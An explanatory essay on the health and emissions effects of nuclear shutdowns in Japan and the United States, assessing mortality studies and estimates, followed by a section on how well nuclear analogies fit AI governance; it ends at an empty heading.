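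Power companies brought old coal, gas and oil plants back into use and imported more fuel, at an average extra cost of about 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014, or 0.65% of GDP. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) examines how the resulting rise in electricity prices affected people's health. Households in each of Japan's ten electricity regions could buy from only one company, which needed government permission to change its rates. Prices therefore rose in sudden steps, at different times and by different amounts in each region. They mostly rose more in regions that had relied more on reactors.

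| Region | Nuclear share before 2011 | Price rise, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% |
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

Neidell and his co-authors used monthly data from 2007 to 2014 for Japan's 21 largest cities, home to 28% of the population. Household electricity use fell a month or two after each price rise, especially in winter. Most Japanese homes outside the north rely on electric air conditioners for heating, so people who cut back were probably colder. The researchers then estimated how temperature affected deaths, and whether the effect changed with the price of electricity. In simplified form,

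$$M = \sum_b (\beta_b + \gamma_b P)\,T_b + \text{adjustments}$$

where $M$ is a city's death rate in a given month, $T_b$ is its exposure to temperature band $b$, and $P$ is the price of electricity. The usual effect of each temperature band is $\beta_b$, and $\gamma_b$ is how much deadlier it becomes as the price rises. The adjustments cover lasting differences between cities, the seasons and nationwide changes such as the energy-saving habits people adopted after the earthquake.

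Very cold weather killed more people when electricity cost more. Neidell and his co-authors estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014, or over 4,500 nationwide if the rest of the country responded in the same way. They compare this with the projected 130 deaths from radiation. In an earlier version of the paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), they concluded that the decision to stop the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself.

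The gap is smaller when deaths from the evacuation are counted. The national estimate of 4,500 deaths is still about twice the accident's toll, but the 1,280 deaths in the cities are fewer than the roughly 2,200 from the evacuation. The conclusion that the shutdown killed more people than the accident therefore depends on extending the city result to the rest of Japan. The national estimate could be too low, because people in rural areas are older, or too high, because more of them heat with kerosene.

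Prices also rose for reasons unrelated to reactors. Oil was expensive in these years, and a sales tax went up in 2014. Okinawa had no nuclear power, and its prices still rose by 14%. If prices in Tokyo would have risen by that much anyway, the shutdown accounts for less than two-thirds of the increase there, and an estimate based on the whole increase would be too high. (Okinawa burned only fossil fuels and biomass, so it was probably more exposed to oil prices than Tokyo would have been with its reactors running.)

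The deaths from cold would have happened even if the replacement plants had caused no air pollution, so they come on top of the kind of harm that researchers estimated for Germany. But they depended on what households paid for electricity. The government could have prevented some of them by subsidising winter bills, and a new reactor that made electricity more expensive could cause similar deaths.

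People used less power both because prices were high and because the government ran campaigns asking them to save it, with different targets for different regions. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka (2023) found that deaths rose where the targets were stricter, mainly on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning.

### The coal that Japan could have stopped burning

Kharecha and Sato (2019), in *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany*, estimated that air pollution from coal power in Japan kills about 12 people per terawatt-hour, compared with 0.77 for gas. They concluded that Japan and Germany could together have prevented 28,000 deaths and 2,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2011 and 2017.

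Most of this total depends on the assumption that both countries could have cut coal by as much as they cut nuclear power. Japan lost roughly 1,800 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity over the seven years. At 12 deaths per terawatt-hour, with a small deduction for deaths caused by nuclear power, this gives up to 21,000 deaths, with a range of 10,500 to 27,300. Germany's share, on the same assumption, is 4,600.

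Coal supplied only about 300 terawatt-hours a year in Japan before the accident, so the estimate of 21,000 deaths assumes that with its reactors running, the country would have given up nearly all its coal power in 2014, when no reactor ran. Nothing suggests that it would have. Coal was cheaper to burn than gas or oil, so companies with plenty of nuclear power would have turned down their gas and oil plants first. The estimate is therefore a poor measure of the deaths the shutdown caused, though a fair one of the deaths a government determined to get rid of coal might have prevented.

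Kharecha and Sato also estimated that the extra fuel Japan actually burned caused about 2,300 deaths and 480 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Over the seven years, coal plants produced 155 terawatt-hours more than they would have at 2010 levels, and gas plants produced 633 more. The toll is low because most of the extra fuel was gas.

The headline figure of 28,000 includes both these 2,300 deaths and the 21,000, which appears to count some of the harm twice. If the reactors had kept running and replaced coal while Japan used the same amount of electricity, the 21,000 would already cover the whole difference.

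But 2,300 is probably too low an estimate of deaths from the pollution the shutdown caused. It excludes the extra oil Japan burned at first and the fuel the reactors could have saved as demand fell and solar power grew. If all 1,800 lost terawatt-hours had displaced coal and gas in the same ratio of about one to four, the estimate would be about 5,400 deaths.

### Fear and a failed regulator

In 2012 an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident "profoundly manmade" and said people could and should have foreseen it. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. TEPCO's staff had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, whose defences could handle about 6 metres. Managers asked for more research instead of building a higher wall. TEPCO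 had also admitted in 2002 to falsifying safety records. Another company's plant at Onagawa, which was closer to the epicentre but stood on higher ground, shut down safely.

A regulator that had missed so much at one plant might have missed as much at others, so Japan had good reason to check every reactor, but less reason to keep almost all of them off until it had finished. Onagawa suggests that some plants were much safer than others, and the government could have let the best-protected ones run while it checked the rest.

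The cost of the shutdown also looks high compared with the risk. The government estimates that compensation, clean-up and dismantling the plant will cost about 23 trillion yen. The extra fuel alone cost 3.1 trillion yen a year, which would equal the cost of the accident every seven or eight years. Before 2011, Japanese reactors had run for about 1,500 reactor-years with one accident on this scale. Fifty reactors with the same record would have one about every 30 years, or every 145 years at the worldwide rate. A single accident is very weak evidence for a rate, and a second one could be worse. But the shutdown would probably have cost more than it saved even if the remaining reactors had been no safer than Fukushima Daiichi.

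In their paper, Kharecha and Sato cite stricter safety rules as a major reason for the shutdown, while in a summary for general readers, *How Energy Choices After Fukushima Impacted Human Health and the Environment* (2019), they call anti-nuclear attitudes a major factor. These causes are hard to separate because public anger helped bring about the stricter rules. A new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, opened in September 2012, and its standards took effect in July 2013. Until then Japan had no credible way to certify a reactor as safe, so much of the early delay was justified. Later delays came from slow reviews, lawsuits and local politicians who withheld consent. But some reviews found serious problems, and in 2024 the authority rejected a reactor at Tsuruga because there might be an active fault beneath it.

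### Fifteen reactors back by 2026

In January 2026, TEPCO restarted Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa on the west coast, its first reactor restart since the accident. That brought the number of reactors restarted since 2011 to 15, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), and another, at Tomari in Hokkaido, should follow in 2027. Owners have permanently closed at least 21 of the original 54 reactors.

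Japan's nuclear output recovered to 101 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Power Technology's *Japan's nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026). That is about a third of the level before the accident. If all of this output replaces gas power, Japan burns around 13 million tonnes less liquefied natural gas a year and emits about 54 million tonnes less carbon dioxide, at Kharecha and Sato's emission rate. Japan's imports of liquefied natural gas fell from a record of about 88 million tonnes in 2014 to about 66 million in 2024, though solar power and lower demand also contributed.

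The number of pollution deaths that nuclear power prevents depends almost entirely on which fuel it replaces. At Kharecha and Sato's rates, 101 terawatt-hours of nuclear power would prevent about 80 deaths a year by replacing gas, or 1,200 by replacing coal.

The government now wants more reactors, partly because AI data centres are expected to need a lot of electricity. It aims for nuclear power to supply about 20% of Japan's electricity by the 2040 fiscal year, up from 9.4% in 2024 (Japan Herald's *Japan proposes rebuilding ageing nuclear plants to meet power demand*). In June 2026 the industry ministry said Japan needed to rebuild two to five ageing reactors by the 2040s and 11 to 14 by the 2050s, according to Reuters. The consultancy GlobalData expects nuclear plants to generate only 123 terawatt-hours in 2035, a little over half of what the 2040 target would require (published by Power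 Technology).

Distrust of the industry is still a problem, and it is partly justified. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant, which is in one of Japan's most dangerous earthquake zones. In July the regulator announced that the company had also tried to hide data after the investigation began. Chubu's president and chairman resigned in September, and the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors at the plant.

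## American reactor closures and the worldwide estimates

The pollution toll of Japan's shutdown depends on whether the reactors would have displaced gas or coal. The United States has better evidence of what replaces a closed reactor. Its nuclear plants have closed one or two at a time over four decades, while the country was moving from coal to gas, and grid records usually show which other plants generated more power as a result. Worldwide estimates are less reliable. The best-known estimate is that nuclear power has saved 1.84 million lives, which people often misread as a measure of the harm done by anti-nuclear fear.

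### Tennessee, 1985: coal

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, stopped all five of its reactors in 1985. Federal inspectors had found 652 violations at its Browns Ferry plant between 1981 and 1984. In March, TVA stopped the three reactors there after trouble with the instruments that measure water level. In August, it stopped the two at Sequoyah because a contractor had concluded that operators might be unable to shut them down safely in an accident. Sequoyah stayed off for about three years and Browns Ferry for at least five.

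*Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini 2014), a draft of a paper published in 2017, found that coal replaced the lost electricity almost one for one. The reactors had produced about 1,800 gigawatt-hours a month. The Paradise coal plant in Kentucky supplied about a quarter of the replacement.

Severnini then examined nearly 56,000 births in the 18 months before and after the shutdown. He compared counties where coal plants raised their output with counties where output hardly changed. Around Paradise, average birth weight fell by 134 grams, or about 4%. Roughly two-thirds of the drop came from slower growth in the womb and the rest from shorter pregnancies.

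The shift to coal is well established, but the effect on babies is much less certain. Dust in the air rose by about as much around another plant, Cumberland, without any clear change in birth weight. Severnini suggests that dust does harm only above a threshold, which the county around Cumberland did not reach. But the result then depends on one county, where something else may have lowered birth weights at the same time.

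The drop is also suspiciously large, at about 11 grams for each extra microgram of dust per cubic metre. The draft puts this at more than twice what earlier studies would predict, but it seems to convert their figures the wrong way round. The earlier studies measured finer particles, which make up only about half of the dust by weight. Converted correctly, their results predict a loss of about 0.4 grams per microgram, so Severnini's estimate is around 27 times as large.

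Regulators had become stricter because of Three Mile Island, but the faults they found at TVA were real, so it would be unfair to blame the shutdown on irrational fear. Browns Ferry had also had a serious fire in 1975, which a worker started by using a candle to look for air leaks.

### California, 2012: gas

San Onofre, on the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego, generated about 8% of California's electricity. On 31 January 2012 plant staff detected a leak in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. Thousands of tubes in both reactors' steam generators were wearing out early. Southern California Edison, which ran the plant, proposed restarting one reactor at reduced power. After waiting eight months without a decision from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, it decided in June 2013 to close the plant.

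Comparing 2012 with 2011 would exaggerate the effect of losing San Onofre, because 2012 was also a dry year. Hydroelectric output fell by almost as much as nuclear output, and gas plants made up for both. Davis and Hausman (2015), in *Market Impacts of a Nuclear Power Plant Closure*, therefore used pre-closure data to estimate how much power each plant generated at each level of demand. They could then calculate which plants would start up if the grid needed another 2,150 megawatts, San Onofre's full capacity.

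They concluded that gas plants within California replaced most of the electricity lost from San Onofre and emitted an extra 9 million tons of carbon dioxide in the first year. At busy times, power lines from the north couldn't carry enough to make up the loss, so plants in the south, some of them expensive, supplied up to 75% of the replacement.

Davis and Hausman estimated that generation cost an extra $350 million in the first year, about as much as San Onofre had cost to operate and maintain. The draft also gives a figure of almost $68,000 an hour, which would be nearly $600 million a year. They thought that closing the plant probably made sense for its owner, but were less sure that it made sense for everyone else, because the extra carbon dioxide did almost $320 million of damage.

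David Adler, Akshaya Jha and Severnini (2020) looked for the same pattern across the country. They found that fossil-fuel plants ran less when new reactors opened from the 1970s onward, and more when reactors later broke down without warning. Breakdowns are useful evidence because nobody schedules them for a time when demand is low or gas is cheap. But an outage of a few weeks is too short for anyone to build a wind farm, so it is weak evidence of what would replace a reactor over ten years.

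### Which closures came from fear

Most of the recent American reactor closures happened mainly for economic reasons. Wholesale electricity prices fell by around half between 2007 and 2012 as fracking made gas cheap and demand for electricity stagnated. Reactor fuel is also cheap, but in 2013 a reactor's staff, maintenance and other operating expenses came to $15.80 per megawatt-hour, four times as much as at an efficient gas plant. *Nuclear Power Dilemma*, a report from the Union of Concerned Scientists, lists cheap gas, weak demand, cheaper renewables and rising operating costs among the main reasons for early closures, along with safety and performance problems.

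| Plant | Closed | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Shoreham, New York | 1989, before commercial operation | Fear that people could not evacuate Long Island |
| Rancho Seco, California | 1989 | A local referendum, after years of poor performance |
| San Onofre, California | 2012 | Worn equipment and doubt about permission to restart |
| Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania | 2019 | Cheap gas |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 2020 | Cheaper power from elsewhere, then storm damage |
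| Indian Point, New York | 2020–21 | The state's safety campaign, and low power prices |
| Palisades, Michigan | 2022 | Cost |

Shoreham is the clearest case of fear closing a reactor. Its owner had spent about $6 billion on the finished plant, which never sold power commercially. In other closures, the effects of fear and cost are harder to separate.

### Indian Point

The two reactors at Indian Point stood 25 miles north of Midtown Manhattan. Andrew Cuomo, New York's governor from 2011 to 2021, had long wanted to close them because he thought evacuating the city would be impossible. The state challenged the owner's application for new licences, and the two sides settled in 2017. The US Energy Information Administration's *New York's Indian Point nuclear power plant closes after 59 years* (2021) adds that low electricity prices and rising costs contributed to the owner's decision to close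 the reactors. One closed in April 2020 and the other in April 2021.

Cuomo's government subsidised reactors in the thinly populated north and west of the state, so he did not oppose nuclear power everywhere. His worry about Indian Point's location was reasonable, because a large accident there could have forced far more people from their homes than Fukushima did. But the closure also did definite harm, which its supporters underestimated.

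Carbon Tax Center's *5 years on the Indian Point disaster is its shutdown* (2025) compares the state's electricity in 2019 and 2024.

| Source | Change in yearly output, 2019 to 2024 (TWh) |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | −17.7 |
| Fossil fuels | +15.4 |
| Wind, solar and wood | +6.2 |
| Hydroelectric | −2.3 |

French (2025), in *Cuomo’s Indian Point shutdown haunts NYC’s electric mix*, reports that New York State's emissions from electricity rose by 22% between 2019 and 2022. The article's publisher, the Carbon Tax Center, campaigns for a tax on emissions, but the figures come from the state's grid operator. Synapse Energy Economics' *IPEC Replacement Energy and Capacity* (2021), which the campaign group Riverkeeper hosts on its website, had forecast that gas use at the state's power plants would keep falling even after Indian Point closed.

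New York had clean electricity upstate, but not enough power lines to carry more of it south to New York City. According to *Power Trends 2022* (2022), the annual report of the grid operator NYISO, fossil fuels supplied 89% of the electricity produced in and around the city in 2021, while over 90% of the electricity produced in the rest of the state was emissions-free.

*Autopsy of a Perfect Policy Failure*, from the free-market think tank FREOPP, estimates that the closure added 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2022. That is somewhat high. Replacing 16 or 17 terawatt-hours with typical gas power would add 6 to 7 million tonnes, though some of New York City's gas plants are old and inefficient, and so emit more.

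A higher carbon price might have changed the outcome. The Carbon Tax Center calculates that a tax of $100 a ton would have been worth about $750 million a year to Indian Point, but power plants in the region were paying around $5 a ton. The plant can no longer reopen because workers have cut up the reactors' insides. *Indian Point Energy Center's Uncertain Future* (Carbonez, 2026) reports growing complaints about how the dismantling is going.

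### Deaths per terawatt-hour

Coal replaced the Tennessee reactors and gas replaced San Onofre and Indian Point, so the harm must have been very different even though the amounts of electricity lost were similar. Researchers usually compare fuels by deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour. Most such comparisons draw on a 2007 article in *The Lancet* by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, who studied European power plants. The figures below are from Our World in Data, which combines their work with newer estimates for renewables and nuclear accidents. The last column multiplies each rate by 16 terawatt-hours, San Onofre's output in a typical year.

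| Source | Deaths per TWh | Deaths from 16 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | 394 |
| Oil | 18.4 | 294 |
| Gas | 2.8 | 45 |
| Hydroelectric | 1.3 | 21 |
| Wind | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Solar | 0.02 | 0.3 |

Gas looks almost harmless next to coal mainly because it releases very little soot and sulphur. It still emits a lot of carbon dioxide, and these figures leave out deaths from climate change. The hydroelectric figure comes mostly from the 1975 collapse of the Banqiao dam in China.

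The death rate for nuclear power depends on how many deaths to attribute to Chernobyl. The world's reactors have produced around 100,000 terawatt-hours, so a toll of 16,000 would raise the rate to about 0.2 deaths per terawatt-hour. Greenpeace's 93,000 would raise it to nearly 1, which is still a third of the rate for gas. Nuclear power is much safer than coal by any of these estimates. Whether it is safer than wind or solar depends on disputed estimates, but the difference is tiny.

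The coal figure is also uncertain. Kharecha and Sato used 12 deaths per terawatt-hour for Japan, where plants have good filters, and estimates for China are much higher. Deaths also depend on how many people live downwind.

### Closing every American reactor

Freese, Chossiere and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Power Generation Phase-Outs Redistribute US Air Quality and Climate-Related Mortality Risk*, simulated the loss of all American reactors at once. The team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used a model of the grid to calculate which remaining plants would run to meet demand and what each would emit. They used a second model to calculate how much ozone and fine particulate matter would form as the pollution moved through the atmosphere. They then estimated how many more people would die from breathing the dirtier air.

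If all American reactors closed, coal, gas and oil plants on the existing grid would replace their output, and an estimated 5,200 more people would die in a year. The reactors produce about 800 terawatt-hours a year, so this is about 6.5 deaths per terawatt-hour lost. Estimates for Germany's phase-out in the 2010s are higher, from about 7 to 21, because coal replaced most of the lost nuclear power there.

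With far more wind and solar power on the grid, extra deaths fell to 260. But, as in Germany, the same wind and solar farms could have replaced coal and gas while the reactors kept running.

Carbon dioxide from that single year on the existing grid could cause another 80,000 to 100,000 deaths from climate change, according to S&P Global's *Total US nuclear shutdown would increase air pollution mortality* (2023). These deaths would occur over the rest of the century. Estimating them requires guesses about how rich people will be and how well they will cope with heat, so the conclusion that deaths would increase is more reliable than the estimate of how many.

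Even the estimate of deaths from air pollution depends heavily on modelling choices. An earlier draft, *Nuclear and Coal Power Generation Phaseouts Redistribute U.S. Air Quality*, put it at 9,200 a year. Nobody proposes closing every reactor at once, and the average of 6.5 deaths could be too high for a single closure in a region with plenty of modern gas plants. A grid that loses one plant can use the best of its spare capacity, but one that loses a fifth of its electricity also has to run old plants that normally stand idle.

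### The 1.84 million lives

Pushker Kharecha and the climate scientist James Hansen (2013) estimated how many deaths nuclear power had prevented worldwide between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that without reactors, the world would have generated the same electricity from about 95% coal and 5% gas. For coal they used 28.7 deaths per terawatt-hour, the average of Markandya and Wilkinson's figures for hard coal and lignite. The calculation is roughly

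$$67{,}000 \times (0.95 \times 28.7 + 0.05 \times 2.8 - 0.07) \approx 1.83 \text{ million}$$

where 67,000 is the number of terawatt-hours that reactors produced and 0.07 is the number of deaths per terawatt-hour from nuclear power itself. Kharecha and Hansen's exact result was 1.84 million. The same method gives about 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions avoided, nearly two years of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels at today's rate.

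The death rates could be about four times too high or too low, so the true number of lives saved could be under half a million or over seven million. The assumption that coal would have replaced 95% of nuclear power is probably too pessimistic. France and Japan turned to nuclear power largely to get away from oil, and without nuclear power some countries would have built more gas plants or used less electricity. But coal was the cheapest large-scale alternative in many countries for most of those years, and neither wind nor solar power could have filled the gap in the 1980s. Nuclear power very probably saved at least several hundred thousand lives.

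People who think fear held back nuclear power often cite this figure, but it counts the benefit of reactors that companies built despite the fear. If protesters had stopped twice as many reactors, the number of lives saved would be lower, although the fear would have done more harm. An estimate of that harm has to begin with the reactors that fear closed or prevented:

$$\text{harm from fear} = \text{electricity lost because of fear} \times (\text{deaths per TWh of replacement} - \text{deaths per TWh of nuclear})$$

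Kharecha and Hansen's work helps with the part in brackets. For the first part, estimates of the number of reactors never built range from a few dozen to nearly 400, and researchers still have to decide how many of those to attribute to fear rather than cost.

Kharecha and Hansen also projected that nuclear power could save about 420,000 lives by 2050 if it replaced only gas, and 7 million if it replaced only coal.

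### Do countries with reactors emit less?

In *Nature Energy*, Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues (2020) compared 123 countries between 1990 and 2014 instead of assuming what reactors replace. Countries that relied more on renewable electricity tended to emit less carbon dioxide per person, but the study found no such tendency for nuclear power. Countries with a lot of one also tended to have less of the other, and Sovacool and his colleagues suggested that this was because the two compete for money, political support and space on the grid.

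This is hard to reconcile with the closures, after which emissions usually rose. The discrepancy probably arises because Sovacool and colleagues averaged each country's figures over several years and then compared the countries. Suppose a rich country emits 12 tonnes per person, builds reactors and gets down to 9, while a poor country without reactors stays at 2. Comparing their averages would link reactors with higher emissions, even though they cut the rich country's emissions by a quarter. Sovacool and colleagues adjusted for income, but this only partly solves the problem, because countries also differ in climate, industry and coal reserves.

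Harrison Fell and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data, mainly by following each country over time. They found that nuclear and renewable electricity were associated with similarly lower emissions, and found no good evidence of crowding out. Sovacool and his co-authors defended their work in a reply. Fell and colleagues have a much stronger case, because their result agrees with the closure studies and with simple physics. A reactor emits about as little carbon dioxide as a wind farm over its lifetime, so it can fail to reduce emissions only if it takes the place of an equally clean source.

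Crowding out might still happen in particular places. A government that commits $35 billion to two reactors can't spend that money on anything else, and the country will burn fossil fuels while it waits for them to open. These are arguments about whether to build new reactors, and the averages for 1990 to 2014 provide little evidence on that question, since few countries started many reactors in those years.

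### Old reactors and new ones

In 2013 American owners spent about $24 per megawatt-hour on fuel and operations at existing reactors. Lazard, an investment bank, estimated in 2025 that electricity from a new reactor would cost $141 to $220 per megawatt-hour, compared with $38 to $78 for a large solar farm and $37 to $86 for onshore wind. A government can therefore have good reason not to build new reactors even if it regrets closing old ones.

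Critics of new reactors also stress how long they take to build. Vogtle's two took more than a decade and should produce around 17 terawatt-hours a year. At $1,500 per kilowatt, the same money would buy 23 gigawatts of solar panels, which would produce about 50 terawatt-hours a year in a sunny state. The first panels could be running within two or three years. If the aim is to burn less coal and gas this decade, solar panels are the better purchase almost everywhere.

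The comparison is less favourable to solar once it supplies a large share of the electricity. New York's grid operator points out that winter demand peaks after sunset and that the wind sometimes drops across the region for days. Batteries can cover an evening, but using them to cover a calm week is still too expensive. Nestor Sepulveda and colleagues (2018) modelled zero-emission grids and found that including plants able to run at any time, such as reactors, cut costs by 10% to 62%. The physicist Leonard Rodberg, a veteran of the movement for alternatives to nuclear power, concluded in 2023 that New York would need about 29 gigawatts of new reactors to clean up its grid by 2040. That is about 15 times the capacity of Indian Point, and at Vogtle's price it would cost over $450 billion.

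Restarting closed reactors costs much less. The federal government is lending up to $4.4 billion to reopen Palisades, Duane Arnold and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, according to the Associated Press's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). The loans come to about $2,000 per kilowatt for 2.25 gigawatts of capacity, though the owners are also spending their own money. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists says the money should go toward safety, because engineers designed most American plants for the storms and floods of an earlier climate.

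Replacing Duane Arnold with cheaper sources, including wind, was supposed to save customers in Iowa $300 million. But technology companies will now pay extra for electricity from two of the three plants, because they want large amounts of carbon-free power for their data centres.

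## How far the nuclear comparisons hold for AI

People who compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons usually want to control it tightly, while people who compare it to nuclear power usually want to build it. Global Times' *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* (2026), an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, takes up a New York Times commentary's idea that Washington treats AI like nuclear weapons and Beijing treats it more like nuclear energy. The idea suited the newspaper, which was complaining about American limits on chip exports, but it doesn't fit Americans such as Marc Andreessen, who draws his lessons from nuclear power. Still, the choice of comparison influences policy, so it matters how well each one fits.

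### Likenesses and differences

The 43 works that Hatz reviewed give similar reasons for comparing AI with nuclear technology. Both came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and violent uses, and could shift the balance of power between rivals. Many authors also see nuclear history as the closest precedent for a technology that might cause a global catastrophe. The works also list similar differences. AI is software, it advances faster, private companies lead its development, outsiders find it hard to monitor, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has made governments agree about the danger.

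The rivalry is less alike than it sounds. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, because most AI isn't a weapon. AI Frontiers points out that even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI adds to a country's power by degrees. This makes AI harder to ban, since there is no obvious line to draw, but it also makes small violations less tempting. (An AI that rapidly improved itself would change that, because a small lead could become a decisive one.)

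AI's harms may also build gradually. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford University's international security centre, CISAC, compares AI to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests in countries that no bomb had hit. AI could cause similarly indirect damage through disinformation, polarisation and loss of trust.

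Coal smoke may be a better comparison than nuclear winter, which begins with a sudden event, a war. Smoke kills people a few at a time, nobody can trace a death to a particular plant, and governments tolerated it for decades. If AI's harms are like that, too little regulation is the likelier mistake, and a treaty designed to prevent a sudden disaster would do little to prevent them.

### How close a match an analogy needs

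Critics often reject nuclear lessons for AI because of these differences. Hatz replies that even without a close match, the comparison provides a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry and warnings about what won't work, and makes ambitious ideas easier to take seriously.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction borrowed the terms of Cold War deterrence, which helped critics explain exactly where the plan differed from nuclear deterrence. But the borrowed name also made the plan sound better tested than it is.

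A nuclear failure is a useful warning for AI only if its cause is present again, so the two cases must match more closely than Hatz allows. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a weak warning against AI treaties that lock in an American lead, because Stalin would probably have rejected a fair plan too.

People can draw ambitious ideas for AI from nuclear history even if the two technologies are hardly alike. But an old proposal is no evidence that a new one would work, and history can also make reckless ideas respectable, as the calls for a Manhattan Project for AI show.

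The review's design also favours its conclusion. Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so authors who thought the comparison worthless were unlikely to be among the 43. *Analysis of key AI analogies* treats analogies more modestly, as a way to explore a future that nobody can model yet. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, worries that people choose precedents that ended reassuringly. The superpowers managed their arms race, so comparing AI to it implies that someone will manage AI as well. The close calls of the Cold War should temper that reassurance.

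### Sole authority and safety standards

The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that writers have neglected three parts of the comparison: who can give the order, how nuclear safety compares with AI safety, and the popular image of AI as a new Manhattan Project.

An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Gibbons compares this to the power of AI company heads, who can individually decide to release models that might harm millions of people. The harm would come later and through others, such as someone who used a model to make a biological weapon. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and some members of Congress want any decision to use nuclear weapons first to involve more than one person.

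The usual defence of sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is that missiles arrive in about thirty minutes. No company has to release an AI model that quickly, which is an argument for limiting the companies, since a law could require outside approval at much less risk. Approval would have to come before release, because a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Nuclear regulators also have numerical standards. The American benchmark is core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. Some of the works in Hatz's review propose a similar rule for AI, which would require developers to show that certain risks are below a fixed threshold. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month.

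That is about 11% a year, roughly a thousand times the reactor benchmark, and the disaster would be far worse than a damaged core. The limit seems strict only when compared with the group's estimate of the risk without it, in one example 75% over a year and a half. Engineers can also estimate a reactor's risk partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves, whereas AI assessors would have to rely mostly on judgement.

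Competition could weaken even these standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns of a race to the bottom in which the US military accepts weaker evidence of safety for AI than for its other critical systems.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI. Gibbons recounts that in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that a government project was coming within a few years and that the country would need it, partly because "random CEOs" should not have the nuclear button.

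Private companies have led AI development so far, whereas the US government funded and controlled the Manhattan Project, although contractors such as DuPont did much of the work. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, notes that the main investors and intellectual property in AI are in the private sector. An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post describes the US government as a "mere tenant" even in its own Genesis Mission, a programme that combines the Energy Department's resources with those of technology companies.

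The Manhattan Project is more useful as a warning about momentum. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Roberto Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the reasons scientists kept working on something they knew was so dangerous. He thinks those reasons sound "eerily similar" to those of AI developers. Many of the scientists had feared that Germany would get a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near one, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project for reasons of conscience. A government AI project might likewise continue after officials learned that their rival was far behind.

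### What makes AI harder or easier to control

Klyman and Piliero note that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 while governments built only two, and that anyone can cheaply remove a published model's safeguards by training it a little further. Speed may be a worse problem. Röhrlich points out that it took over a decade after the Second World War to set up the first international nuclear authority. The AI Futures Project expects that, at full speed, AI development would take only 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all mental work.

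AI's lack of a shared shock like Hiroshima probably matters less than many scholars suppose. Hiroshima made governments take international control seriously, but they still failed to agree on it in 1946.

Chips are the main advantage for anyone who wants to control AI. Few companies can make advanced chips, and Klyman and Piliero report that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's compute. An agreement between their two governments would therefore cover most of the hardware.

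Private leadership has some advantages too. Companies have to obey domestic law, and courts and legislatures can usually find out more about a company than about a secret weapons laboratory. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that domestic governance of AI is more urgent than international frameworks.

The kind of danger AI poses may also help. American bombs in 1946 threatened the Soviet Union much more than they threatened the United States. An AI that escaped control would threaten its owner as well, so a government that believed in this danger would have reason to be careful whatever its rival did, and even to help its rival be careful. Klyman and Piliero say the United States shared the technology of coded locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, and they want something similar for AI. But Jeffrey Ding (2024), whose work Hatz reviews, found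 that sharing more complex nuclear safety technology required a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. With AI, a shared technique that makes a model more reliable might also make it more useful to the rival's army.

Klyman and Piliero also propose limiting behaviour rather than technology. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 restricted how closely American and Soviet warships could approach each other, without limiting the ships. A similar agreement for AI could require countries to announce large training runs, and it wouldn't go out of date whenever models improved.

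### What takes the place of coal

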